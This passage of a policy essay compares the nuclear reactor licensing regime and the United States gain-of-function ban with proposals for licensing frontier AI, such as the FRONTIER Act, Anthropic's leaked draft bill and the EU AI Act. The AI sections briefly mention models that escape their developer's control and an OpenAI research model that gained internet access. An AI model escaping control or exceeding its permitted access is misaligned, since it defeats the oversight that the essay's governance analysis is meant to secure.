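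The ban could therefore have a perverse effect, because it stops a federal laboratory with a safety committee and a duty to report accidents from spending public money on an experiment that a company could still pay for itself, provided it obeyed other laws such as the select agent rules. The ban also does not cover purely computational work, including the design of new pathogens, unless the work involves a foreign country or organization that the government has listed as a concern.

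The American Society for Microbiology objects that the definitions are so broad that the ban will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. The worry about the ban is reasonable, but making public facilities safer would not reveal what happens in private ones.

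The government is still implementing the policy. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. NIH has also proposed extending its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all hazardous biological research, and took comments on the draft until 19 October. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents this as an effort to keep up with new risks, but the new rules would still be a condition of funding.

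### From small failures to catastrophes

None of this evidence is about catastrophes, which are too rare to compare. The two worst reactor accidents were at Chernobyl, run by the Soviet state, and Fukushima Daiichi, run by a private company, Tokyo Electric Power. Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a disaster directly, so she has to assume that reactors with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a disaster.

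That presumption is plausible when small and large accidents have the same causes, such as worn valves or tired staff. It does not hold for a machine like the collider, where no smaller accident would come before a catastrophe.

The studies are better evidence of how operators respond to pressure than of whether public operators are safer. Profit gives a reactor's owner a reason to prevent accidents that would shut the plant, but too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the owner, because the owner cannot be made to pay for damage beyond what it owns (the judgment-proof problem). A frontier AI developer likewise has good reason to prevent failures that its customers notice.

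Penalties change behaviour only if the operator has something to lose. Losing federal grants for five years could ruin a university laboratory but would not affect a company funded by investors. Officials may also hesitate to threaten a government laboratory with this penalty if the country depends on it, for the reasons Konisky and Teodoro give.

Hausman's explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and she warns that her result might not hold if the rules became laxer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close commercial reactors but not most of the Department of Energy's own facilities. In Konisky and Teodoro's study, most of the public operators belonged to cities and states and had to obey federal law. But even though the regulator was outside the operators' chain of command, it was less willing to fine another government than a company.

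## How does a nuclear licence turn a private risk into a publicly authorized one?

Regulators hesitate to punish other governments, but they have real power over companies, especially the owners of nuclear reactors. Every commercial reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can withdraw it. Reactor licensing is the oldest working model of a private firm running a catastrophic risk with public permission. A bad accident could kill thousands of people and empty a city, but the catastrophe would be regional rather than global.

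The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear power a government monopoly, as Chief Justice Warren Burger recounted in a 1978 opinion. Congress later decided that private companies should help develop it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them build and own reactors under the supervision of the Atomic Energy Commission, which also ran the weapons plants at Hanford and Rocky Flats.

### From application to shutdown

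On the traditional route, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it starts the reactor. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for both at once. The application describes the site, the design and the company's finances, and includes a safety analysis, which sets out what could go wrong and how the plant would prevent or contain it.

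In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that public safety depended on identifying every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents very unlikely, and protecting people from any that happened. Engineers could not yet calculate the probability of an accident, so they imagined severe ones, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required several separate barriers between the fuel and the public.

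The regulator's staff check the analysis, and so does the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reports publicly. The commission may license the reactor only if it finds that operation will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The 1954 Act does not define these words, and according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, Congress left the commission to give them practical meaning. The NRC now presumes that a plant meets the standard if it complies with the regulations, but it can demand more if a new danger turns up.

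The law requires a public hearing before the regulator grants a construction permit. Neighbours, unions and local governments can take part if they show that the plant would affect them. But the regulator decides which dangers to consider. In 1967, an opponent of two reactors planned for the Florida coast argued that Cuba might attack them. According to the court's opinion on Justia, the opponent said that the political situation in 1967 was a poor guide to the years up to 2011, when the reactors would still be running. The hearing board allowed the opponent to take part, but the Atomic Energy Commission ruled that companies did not have to design reactors against enemy attack, and an appeals court upheld the ruling.

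Parties who lose at the hearing can go to a federal appeals court. Unlike the opponents of the Brookhaven collider, they do not have to get past sovereign immunity, because Congress provided for this review. But judges give the regulator a good deal of freedom. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an appeals court had improperly intruded into the commission's decision-making. In a later case, summarized by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the judges held that Congress had let the commission decide whether to proceed despite an acknowledged risk.

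Once a reactor is running, NRC inspectors work at the site full time. The NRC can fine the owner, order changes, or suspend or revoke the licence. In 1987, it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years.

A licence also gives the owner some protection. It lasts 40 years, and the owner can apply to renew it for 20 more. During that time, the NRC can require improvements beyond adequate protection only if they would substantially increase safety and be worth their cost.

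### A new kind of reactor near Detroit

In January 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 35 miles from Detroit and 30 miles from Toledo. This new type of reactor was designed to produce about 1.2 times as much nuclear fuel as it consumed. The advisory committee's report on its safety was, as the Supreme Court later put it, "at best noncommittal." The Atomic Energy Commission still issued a provisional construction permit that August without a public hearing, as the law then allowed.

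Three trade unions objected, and the commission confirmed the permit in 1959 after seven months of hearings. It found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could operate at the site without undue risk. But it acknowledged that nobody had yet positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant release of radioactive material. It expected research to settle the question before the reactor started.

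The unions argued that the commission had to be as certain about safety before construction as before operation. An appeals court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers* (1961), with two justices dissenting. The majority held that the Act makes the commission responsible for protecting the public and lets it decide by regulation what safety requires at each stage. The commission had to find adequate protection before the reactor ran, but could put off that finding until then.

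The justices checked that the commission had made the findings the law required, and noted that the unions did not dispute the evidence for them. They did not themselves decide whether the reactor was safe. Under this arrangement, Congress writes the standard, the commission (not the company or its neighbours) decides how much safety it requires, and the courts check that the commission has followed the law.

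Justice William Douglas warned in his dissent that by the time a company has spent millions on a reactor, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. The majority replied that the company was building at its own risk and might lose everything, and that the commission had no authority to take the investment into account. In 1954, industry witnesses had complained to Congress that a company might build a reactor and then be refused a licence to run it, but Congress left the bill unchanged.

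The commission licensed the reactor in 1963. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. The accident shows that the advisory committee had good reason to be cautious, and that a company can meet every requirement of the procedure and still have an accident. It does not show that the money already spent had swayed the commission, as Douglas had feared it would.

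### One-thousandth of everyday danger

For about two decades, regulators declared reactors safe enough without estimating the remaining risk, because nobody had a method for doing so until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the advisory committee recommended numerical goals, and in 1986 the NRC adopted a policy with two general aims. A plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity.

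To measure success, the NRC chose a limit of 0.1 per cent. A plant's accidents should add no more than that to the average nearby resident's risk of accidental death, and its operation should add no more than that to the risk of dying of cancer. An American's yearly chance of dying in an accident is about 5 in 10,000, and the chance of dying of cancer is about 2 in 1,000. The limits are therefore:

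Accidental death, for people within a mile of the plant: 0.0005 × 0.001 = 5 in 10 million a year

Cancer death, for people within ten miles: 0.002 × 0.001 = 2 in a million a year

If 100,000 people lived within ten miles of a plant that only just met the cancer goal, the plant would cause 0.2 cancer deaths a year, or 12 over 60 years. Other causes of cancer would kill about 12,000 of its neighbours over the same period. Most people would call this a small risk.

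The numerical limits give each neighbour the same protection however many neighbours the plant has. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer goal was, for this reason, a goal for individuals rather than society. Such limits are a poor guide to global risks. A machine that endangered everyone could meet the goal for accidental death with a 5-in-10-million chance of causing extinction each year, or 4,000 expected deaths a year.

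The committee's 1980 proposal would have dealt with this better. It set limits on total deaths and gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths, and one that killed all eight billion people would count nearly a hundred times as heavily as it would without the weighting. The NRC did not adopt this weighting.

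The 1986 goals are also not legal requirements. The NRC uses them to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, and decided in 1990 that risk calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It does use a benchmark of less than one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year of severe core damage. If each of about 95 American reactors had exactly that risk, the country would expect about one such accident a century. In 1993 the staff gave up trying to define a "large release" of radioactive material after finding that every definition they tried made the target far stricter than the health goals. An earlier version of the policy excluded sabotage because there was no basis for measuring its risk.

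The NRC's history of its safety goals describes setting safety criteria, which was part of the advisory committee's work, as a "predominantly social and political task". Elected politicians wrote the words "adequate protection", but appointed commissioners chose the figure of 0.1 per cent. They chose it in public, and Congress could have overruled them. No one made the strangelet bound at Brookhaven publicly accountable to the same degree.

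### The limit on damages

Companies were slow to build reactors after 1954 because they feared that a single accident could bankrupt them. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, their representatives said the companies would not go ahead unless Congress limited their liability. Congress did so in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, whose declared purposes were to protect the public and encourage the industry. The act capped total compensation for one accident at $560 million.

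By 1978, most of that money would have come from the industry. The owners of 63 reactors would have contributed $5 million each, or $315 million in total. Private insurers would have paid $140 million and the federal government the remaining $105 million.

The cap is much higher today. In 2024, Congress extended the Act through 2065. Each site must now carry $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must pay up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, these could provide roughly $16 billion. Japan's government estimates the total cost of the Fukushima accident, including dismantling the reactors, at well over $100 billion.

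In 1973, people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina sued to have the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for nuclear accidents, declared unconstitutional. They won in the district court. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), the judge held that the cap allowed the destruction of property without compensation and irrationally placed the cost of accidents on a few citizens. He also thought it encouraged carelessness. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* notes that the government's Reactor Safety Study had predicted $1.7 billion in damage from a major accident at a small plant. The cap was about a third of that.

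The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978) overturned the ruling. The justices held that warm water in two nearby lakes was enough of an injury to give the neighbours standing to sue, and left open whether fear of a nuclear accident would have been. They also accepted the trial judge's finding that Duke Power would probably not have completed the plants without the Act. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but objected that an interest in a lake's temperature should not entitle anyone to challenge a law about compensation for a disaster.

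On the main question, the Court held that Congress had acted rationally. It reasoned that any cap would be arbitrary to some extent, that an accident costing more than $560 million was extremely unlikely, and that Congress had promised to take whatever action it thought necessary if one happened. The Court called the Act a "reasonably just substitute" for ordinary lawsuits, because victims would not have to prove that the company was at fault, and without the Act they would have to sue a company whose money might soon run out. It also rejected the argument that the cap encouraged carelessness, because the licensing process was as strict as before and the plant's owner would probably suffer the largest loss.

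The argument about carelessness is fairly good as long as the regulator is strict. A reactor's owner could never pay for the worst accident anyway, so safety has to depend mainly on licensing. The argument about fair compensation is weaker. The Court gave the neighbours standing because the plants would probably not have existed without the Act, but then compared the cap with the lawsuits they could have brought if the plants had existed without it. If the plants would not have been built, the neighbours gave up their safety as well as an uncertain lawsuit.

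Congress's promise to act also does not give victims a right to be paid, as the families who lived downwind of the Trinity test found. In *Confronting risks*, the political scientist Steve Vanderheiden (2011) calls the liability limits "possibly unjustified" and thinks nuclear power could not compete with fossil fuels without these limits and other subsidies. If he is right, neighbours help subsidize other people's electricity by bearing a risk for which they would not be fully compensated.

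### What the company receives

A licence allows a company to operate one reactor of an approved design, in one place, for a fixed period. The company controls the daily work, which includes many small judgments about danger. It also chooses whether and where to build and when to apply, while the NRC can only approve, refuse or attach conditions. The NRC cannot order a company to build a safer kind of power station instead.

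The government keeps the power to set the standard, to judge whether the reactor meets it, and to change or end the permission. It also bears part of the risk, since somebody has to deal with any damage above the liability cap. Congress gives the NRC the power to decide how much risk the public should bear, and the NRC does not pass that power on to the company. The licence only allows the company to expose its neighbours to a danger that the NRC has considered.

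The licence largely meets the Kantian objection and the objection from domination, because the owners of Peach Bottom could not decide on their own to keep the reactor running. Cordelli's worry about profit remains, since the operators who slept on duty there worked for a company that lost money whenever the reactor stopped.

The value of a licence also depends on the regulator that grants it. If the regulator wants the project to succeed or hides its doubts, the licence does little more for the neighbours than a company policy would.

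### Promoters, regulators and neighbours

The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. For developmental reactors like the one near Detroit, the 1954 Act limited it to the minimum regulation needed to protect the public. The commission had spent years encouraging companies to build reactors, so it had an obvious reason to find them safe.

Congress responded in 1974 by giving the licensing work to the NRC, but not the decision about whether the country should use nuclear energy. In a letter about its origins, the NRC says it has "only one mission", to assure that the public has adequate protection if the country uses nuclear energy.

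Companies can still influence an independent regulator. They know more about their own plants than anyone else, and trade groups have the staff to take part in every consultation. When the NRC was developing its safety goals, two industry-linked groups, the Atomic Industrial Forum and the Electric Power Research Institute, proposed goals of their own, which ordinary residents rarely do.

The record does not suggest that the industry simply controls its regulator, though. President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) criticizes the NRC as far too cautious. According to the order, the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. The NRC is only part of the explanation for this decline, because it cannot license reactors that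 nobody orders. Vanderheiden, writing in 2011, counted no new orders since 1978 and put the cost of nuclear electricity at about 50 per cent above that of coal or gas.

A reactor's neighbours have given only weak consent, because they can vote for Congress, speak at a hearing and go to court, but cannot refuse. Vanderheiden describes the choice between nuclear power and fossil fuels as moving risk from one group of people to another. More reactors would slightly reduce the danger of climate change for a great many people and increase the danger of an accident for a smaller number. He discusses John Harsanyi's example of someone in New York who is offered a much better job in Chicago but has to fly there and might die in a crash. Harsanyi thinks it irrational to refuse the job because of such a small chance. However, the traveller is rewarded for taking the risk, while a reactor's neighbour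 bears more risk than a customer 200 miles away and gets the same electricity.

Local governments can sometimes block a plant in practice. In 1983, Suffolk County on Long Island concluded that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant, and declined to take part in an emergency plan. The NRC granted the plant a full licence in 1989 anyway. By then, the owner had agreed with New York State to close it, and the plant, which had cost about $6 billion, never sold power commercially. The county's refusal worked because it made operating the plant politically impossible, and a community with less money and influence might not have succeeded. People across Lake Erie in Canada, who would also have been exposed to an accident at Lagoona Beach, had no representation in Congress.

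### The rewriting of 2025 and 2026

Trump's order of 23 May 2025 adds "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" to the NRC's mission and requires the agency to consider the economic and national security benefits of more nuclear power in licensing decisions. The order relies on a 2024 law in which Congress told the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. But the order also brings back part of the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power that Congress tried to remove in 1974.

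The order also gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and enforces the deadline by capping the hourly fees that the NRC charges applicants. A deadline can be useful, since the NRC earns more from a slow review, at the applicant's expense. The law still requires a finding of adequate protection, so the NRC ought to refuse if serious doubts remain after 18 months. In practice, its staff will be under pressure to resolve the doubts in the applicant's favour, because refusing would mean rejecting a project that the president wants.

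Other parts of the order weaken the checks described above. The NRC must cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum and limit its reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" questions. It must also streamline public hearings and set strict conditions on when it can demand design changes during construction. The NRC was due to finish the whole revision of its rules by 23 November 2026.

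In April 2026, the NRC (2026) removed provisions listing the environmental findings that an official must make at certain reactor hearings. The same month, it published Part 53, a new licensing framework that leaves the older routes open. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53 as less prescriptive and suited to designs that differ from today's water-cooled reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that officials changed a proposal on health objectives after a public consultation in which some commenters called earlier drafts too rigid.

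The most disputed change concerns radiation standards. The NRC has long used the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. It therefore requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are below the legal limit. The order calls the model flawed and asks the NRC to consider fixed limits instead.

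In July 2026, the NRC proposed new rules that followed the order only in part. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the NRC found no adequate scientific support for a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the NRC's proposal describes the no-threshold model as the most appropriate basis for protecting people. This is evidence that the NRC can still disagree with the president on a scientific question.

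But the proposal also drops the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle. Edwin Lyman, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), objects that it would allow higher doses merely to save the industry money. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) quotes the NRC's own draft analysis, in which the agency expects workers to receive more radiation, with possible health effects "of unknown magnitude".

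The extra cancers may be few, and a public body is entitled to decide that cheaper electricity is worth a small increase in risk. But if the NRC still believes that no dose is entirely safe, it is proposing to accept some avoidable harm without knowing how much. The 1986 safety goals were meant to stop regulators from doing this.

The president's growing control over the NRC can also be defended as more democratic, because voters can punish a president for a bad reactor policy more easily than they can punish a commissioner. In 1981, the NRC did not have to obey Ronald Reagan's order on analysing the costs of new rules, because Congress had made it independent, although it voluntarily followed the spirit of the order. Trump's order directs the NRC's staffing, deadlines and priorities, and in June 2025 he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. But the benefits of a quick approval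 arrive at once, while an accident may happen decades after the president has left office. An independent regulator is meant to resist the temptation to favour quick approvals for this reason.

### Reactors without a licence

A second order issued the same day, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), lets some companies avoid the NRC at first. The 1974 law left most of the Department of Energy's reactors outside the NRC's authority, but not those meant to demonstrate that a design is suitable for commercial use. The order classifies the testing of advanced reactors as research if the department has sufficient control over the reactors and they do not produce commercial power, so the department can approve them itself.

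The order required the department to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories, with the aim that each would achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction by 4 July 2026. In August 2025, the department selected 11 projects from ten companies. For each approved application, the energy secretary assigns a team to help the company. The team includes people from the offices that can approve or oppose the project, and all its members report directly to the secretary.

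This arrangement has some justification. Test reactors are usually much smaller than commercial ones and contain less radioactive material, and the government tested dozens of reactors in Idaho under similar arrangements. An elected president also announced the policy openly, so the companies did not authorize themselves. But the Idaho reactors belonged to the government, while the new reactors are products that companies hope to sell. The department that wants them to succeed also helps the applicants and judges the reactors' safety, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did before 1974.

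Its judgment will also matter after the tests end. Under the order on the NRC, designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested and found to work safely will get a faster route to a commercial licence. The NRC must consider only the risks that come from the new use, not those the departments have already addressed.

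## What would a licence for frontier AI authorize, and what exists so far?

A company that wants to run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States normally has to convince a public body that the reactor is safe enough. Neither American nor European law requires a company to do the same before it trains or releases an AI model. Politicians and AI developers have proposed licences for AI since 2023, but they have used the word for arrangements that differ widely in who decides whether a model goes ahead.

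### Which kinds of oversight authorize a risk?

Suppose a company plans to train a model that might escape its control or help somebody make a biological weapon. At a minimum, a government can require the company to notify officials before training begins. It can also require tests for dangerous abilities. These requirements produce information, but neither authorizes the risk, because the company still decides what to do.

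Under a rule of approval before release, a company may not sell a model until an official finds that it meets a standard. Approval authorizes the danger from people using the model, provided the official considered that danger. It does not cover anything that happens earlier, when the model could escape from the company or thieves could copy it. For example, the OpenAI research model that gained access to the internet in 2026 was not on sale.

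Approval before training covers those earlier dangers, but the regulator has to judge a model that does not exist yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could introduce this approval gradually. Companies would start by notifying the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do, and eventually they would need permission, as companies do for rocket launches. Regulators would then make a second decision, on release, after independent tests of the finished model, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

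A court-ordered stop reverses the licensing procedure, since the company goes ahead unless the government persuades a judge to prevent it. If the government does not go to court, its inaction does not authorize the model, because officials may have lacked the evidence or staff to object. A legislature that creates such a power has arguably chosen to permit everything the courts do not stop, but it makes that choice about models in general, before anyone knows what a particular model can do, so the authorization is very loose.

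Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the law tolerates a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, and the best tests show only that the chance lies somewhere between zero and one in 100. These tests can't prove the model either safe or dangerous, so it stays off the market if the company has to prove it safe, and goes on sale if the government has to prove it dangerous.

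### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also called for independent audits. Critics suspected that OpenAI was trying to keep smaller rivals out.

Licensing can have that effect. A $10 million application would take up 0.1 per cent of a $10 billion AI budget, but a fifth of a $50 million one. The usual solution is to license only the largest projects. Belfield expects a rule for the largest training runs to affect only a few companies, once or twice a year. This is a good answer as long as dangerous models remain expensive to train. Altman had become less keen on licensing by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be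 disastrous.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework in September 2023. It proposed that an independent body license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or systems for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have had to test their models before release, manage the risks and report incidents. The framework left the most important decision, how safe a model had to be, to the new body.

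In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that governments should not wait for harm before acting, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and copies can spread quickly. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and some way to enforce the standards. They discussed licensing as one option for enforcement, and warned that it could burden innovation and that companies might capture the regulator.

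Hawley and Blumenthal came closer to a working system with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) would have had to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Those that released a model without taking part would have faced a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the bill did not require models to pass the tests, so a company could still have released a model after the government learned it was dangerous.

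### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill in late 2026 is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is before the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It is still a proposal, and as of mid-September no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

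The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. This largely meets the objection that such rules protect incumbents, because the incumbents carry most of the burden. Each of these developers must hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor that the Department of Commerce licenses. The bill does not require a licence for the models themselves.

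The auditor assesses whether the company's precautions are good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is close to comparing expected deaths with expected lives saved. A model with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people would cause 800,000 expected deaths, and could meet the standard if the auditor expected it to save a million lives. The nuclear standard of adequate protection, by contrast, does not let a reactor's owner make up for an unsafe design by promising cheap electricity.

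Most arguments for public authority leave it to the public, or at least to someone independent of the company, to judge whether a gain for some people justifies a danger to everyone. Under the bill, a private firm hired by the developer would make that judgment. Commerce would have some control, because it must approve the auditor's methods and can withdraw its licence, for instance if models the auditor verified turn out to be inadequately safe. Otherwise the auditor would face few consequences, because the bill protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct. The public would see only a redacted version of each assessment.

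The bill also gives the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out the procedure. The Secretary can issue a 45-day provisional order after a preliminary determination. A final order lasts 90 days, requires a written finding, and can continue only with a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in federal court. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million per violation per day.

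This is a power to stop models, so if the evidence remains uncertain, the company can eventually proceed. But the provisional order lets officials act cautiously while they gather evidence. The power also covers models that a company uses only internally, which approval before release would not. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. This is harder to defend, because it would repeat for AI the exemption from outside regulation that government laboratories have long had.

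An order to stop is almost useless against an open-weight model that has already been released. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run or alter a copy. Under the bill, an order against a model would normally apply to modified versions too, and to anyone who knowingly joins the developer in the prohibited activity, but it could not remove copies from the computers of strangers abroad. This is a strong argument for requiring approval before a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Open weights also let small firms and independent researchers study a model without its developer's permission, which is a reason to approve harmless models quickly. The bill takes a smaller step than requiring approval, counting publication of the weights as a substantial modification that calls for a new risk assessment.

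The July bill would stop states from making their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk. Its predecessor, a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have gone further by overriding, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" AI development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework so far but thought this clause made it harmful on balance. Bullock would have accepted replacing state rules with equivalent federal ones, which the July bill comes close to doing.

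### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal court for an order blocking the model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

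According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. The evaluators would certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Bullock predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

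There is a serious case for having a judge make these decisions, because a judge who does not have to defer to officials is a check on an official with a grudge. By October, the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in one dispute and forced it to withdraw two models in another. But wrongly stopping a model loses the company money and delays its customers, while nobody can undo the mistake of allowing a catastrophic one. The FRONTIER Act deals with official grudges better, by letting the Secretary act first and requiring the government to justify the action soon afterwards.

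Hashim concedes that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including company security and the treatment of models that escape containment or automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The draft is still hard to reconcile with the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Anthropic argued that transparency was no longer sufficient and that governments needed to play a larger role.

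### What the European Union and the states require

The European Union's AI Act already gives a public body power over the most capable models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines since 2 August. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

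The Act combines notification and testing with a power to intervene later, and does not require the Commission to approve a model before its release. It also exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts much of what companies do with unreleased models beyond the Commission's reach.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Under both laws, the company writes its own framework. This is an improvement on a voluntary policy, because a company that breaks its promises now breaks the law, but the law does little to ensure that the promises are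 good. According to Bullock, Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that states have enacted modest laws that mirror industry practice, but not stricter ones. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

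Bullock doubts that states could run a stricter system. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, but it gives no agency explicit power to write the detailed rules. The companies will pay the auditors, who will have a reason to go easy on them. Bullock thinks that only the federal government has enough staff and experience to supervise such work, and that it should start building this expertise now because it will take years. This is a good objection to licensing by fifty separate states, but not to licensing in general. The federal government may also lack the will to supervise the companies. Bullock notes that the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, who would have the power under the FRONTIER Act to stop models, has generally been sceptical about AI safety.

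### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can review a model for up to 30 days before its release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the main concerns as advanced cyber capabilities and other threats to national security. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that Section 3(c) of the order does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created such a system without a new or existing law giving him the power.

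In practice, the process has been less voluntary. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group vetted by the government, and said it did not want this to become the long-term default. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finalized the framework in August but did not publish it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information.

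Because the president is elected, his approval would carry more authority than that of a company's own board if the law gave him the decision, but it does not. If a company can lawfully refuse the review, the government is only offering advice, and if it cannot refuse, officials are using a power that Congress has not granted. In either case, the public cannot tell what the government checked or what it was prepared to accept.

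Secret conditions also make the free speech objection much stronger. The James Madison Institute warns that officials with power over a company's revenue could extract concessions, at first reasonable ones and eventually control over what a model may tell people. American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the development of AI models, although it clearly protects published research. A statute could reduce the danger by limiting officials to catastrophic harm, as the FRONTIER Act does. The Act also excludes the risk from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form.

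RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the restrictions threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A review that ends within 30 days delays a company by a month at most. An open-ended limit on customers, under unpublished rules, sets it back further and makes planning difficult. The objection is therefore stronger against this arrangement than against a licence with a published standard and a deadline. Even a good American licence would not bind Chinese developers, though, and only international agreements could do that.

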